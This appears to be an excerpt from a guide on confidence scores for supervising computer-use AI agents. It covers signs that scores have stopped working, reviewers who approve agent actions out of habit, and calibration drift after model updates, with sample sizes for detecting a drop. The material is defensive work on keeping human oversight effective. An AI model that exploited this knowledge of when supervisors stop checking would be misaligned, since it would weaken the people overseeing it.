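| The scores never vary | Nearly all runs get a similar score, and the AUROC is close to 0.5 |
| Users have stopped looking | They accept low-scoring runs as often as high-scoring ones and rarely open the evidence |
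| Users distrust everything | They reject more correct runs without catching more errors |
| The scores are out of date | Runs rated at 90% no longer succeed about 90% of the time |

Users have no reason to keep looking at a confidence score that never changes after the first week. This problem is easy to overlook because a constant score can still be well calibrated.

Users can also stop looking at a display that works. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading an agent's reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too much time or attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it, because they start approving requests out of habit and, by doing less of the work themselves, lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.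 Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens with computer-use agents. But it is a reason to repeat the user test after several months, with people who have used the agent throughout.

A model update can suddenly make the confidence scores wrong. The old confidence method may also not be the best one for the new model, since the rankings in the Argus benchmark hardly carried over from open models to closed ones. A problem can take a long time to show up in the logs. If runs rated at 90% now succeed only 70% of the time, checking 50 runs will probably be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop to 85% would take about 300.

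Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning evaluations at regular intervals, because an agent can become less reliable as websites and software change. A developer can keep a fixed set of tasks to rerun at these intervals and whenever the model changes, before users see any scores from the new version. The logs should record the model version for every run, so results from the old model don't count towards the new one's track record.
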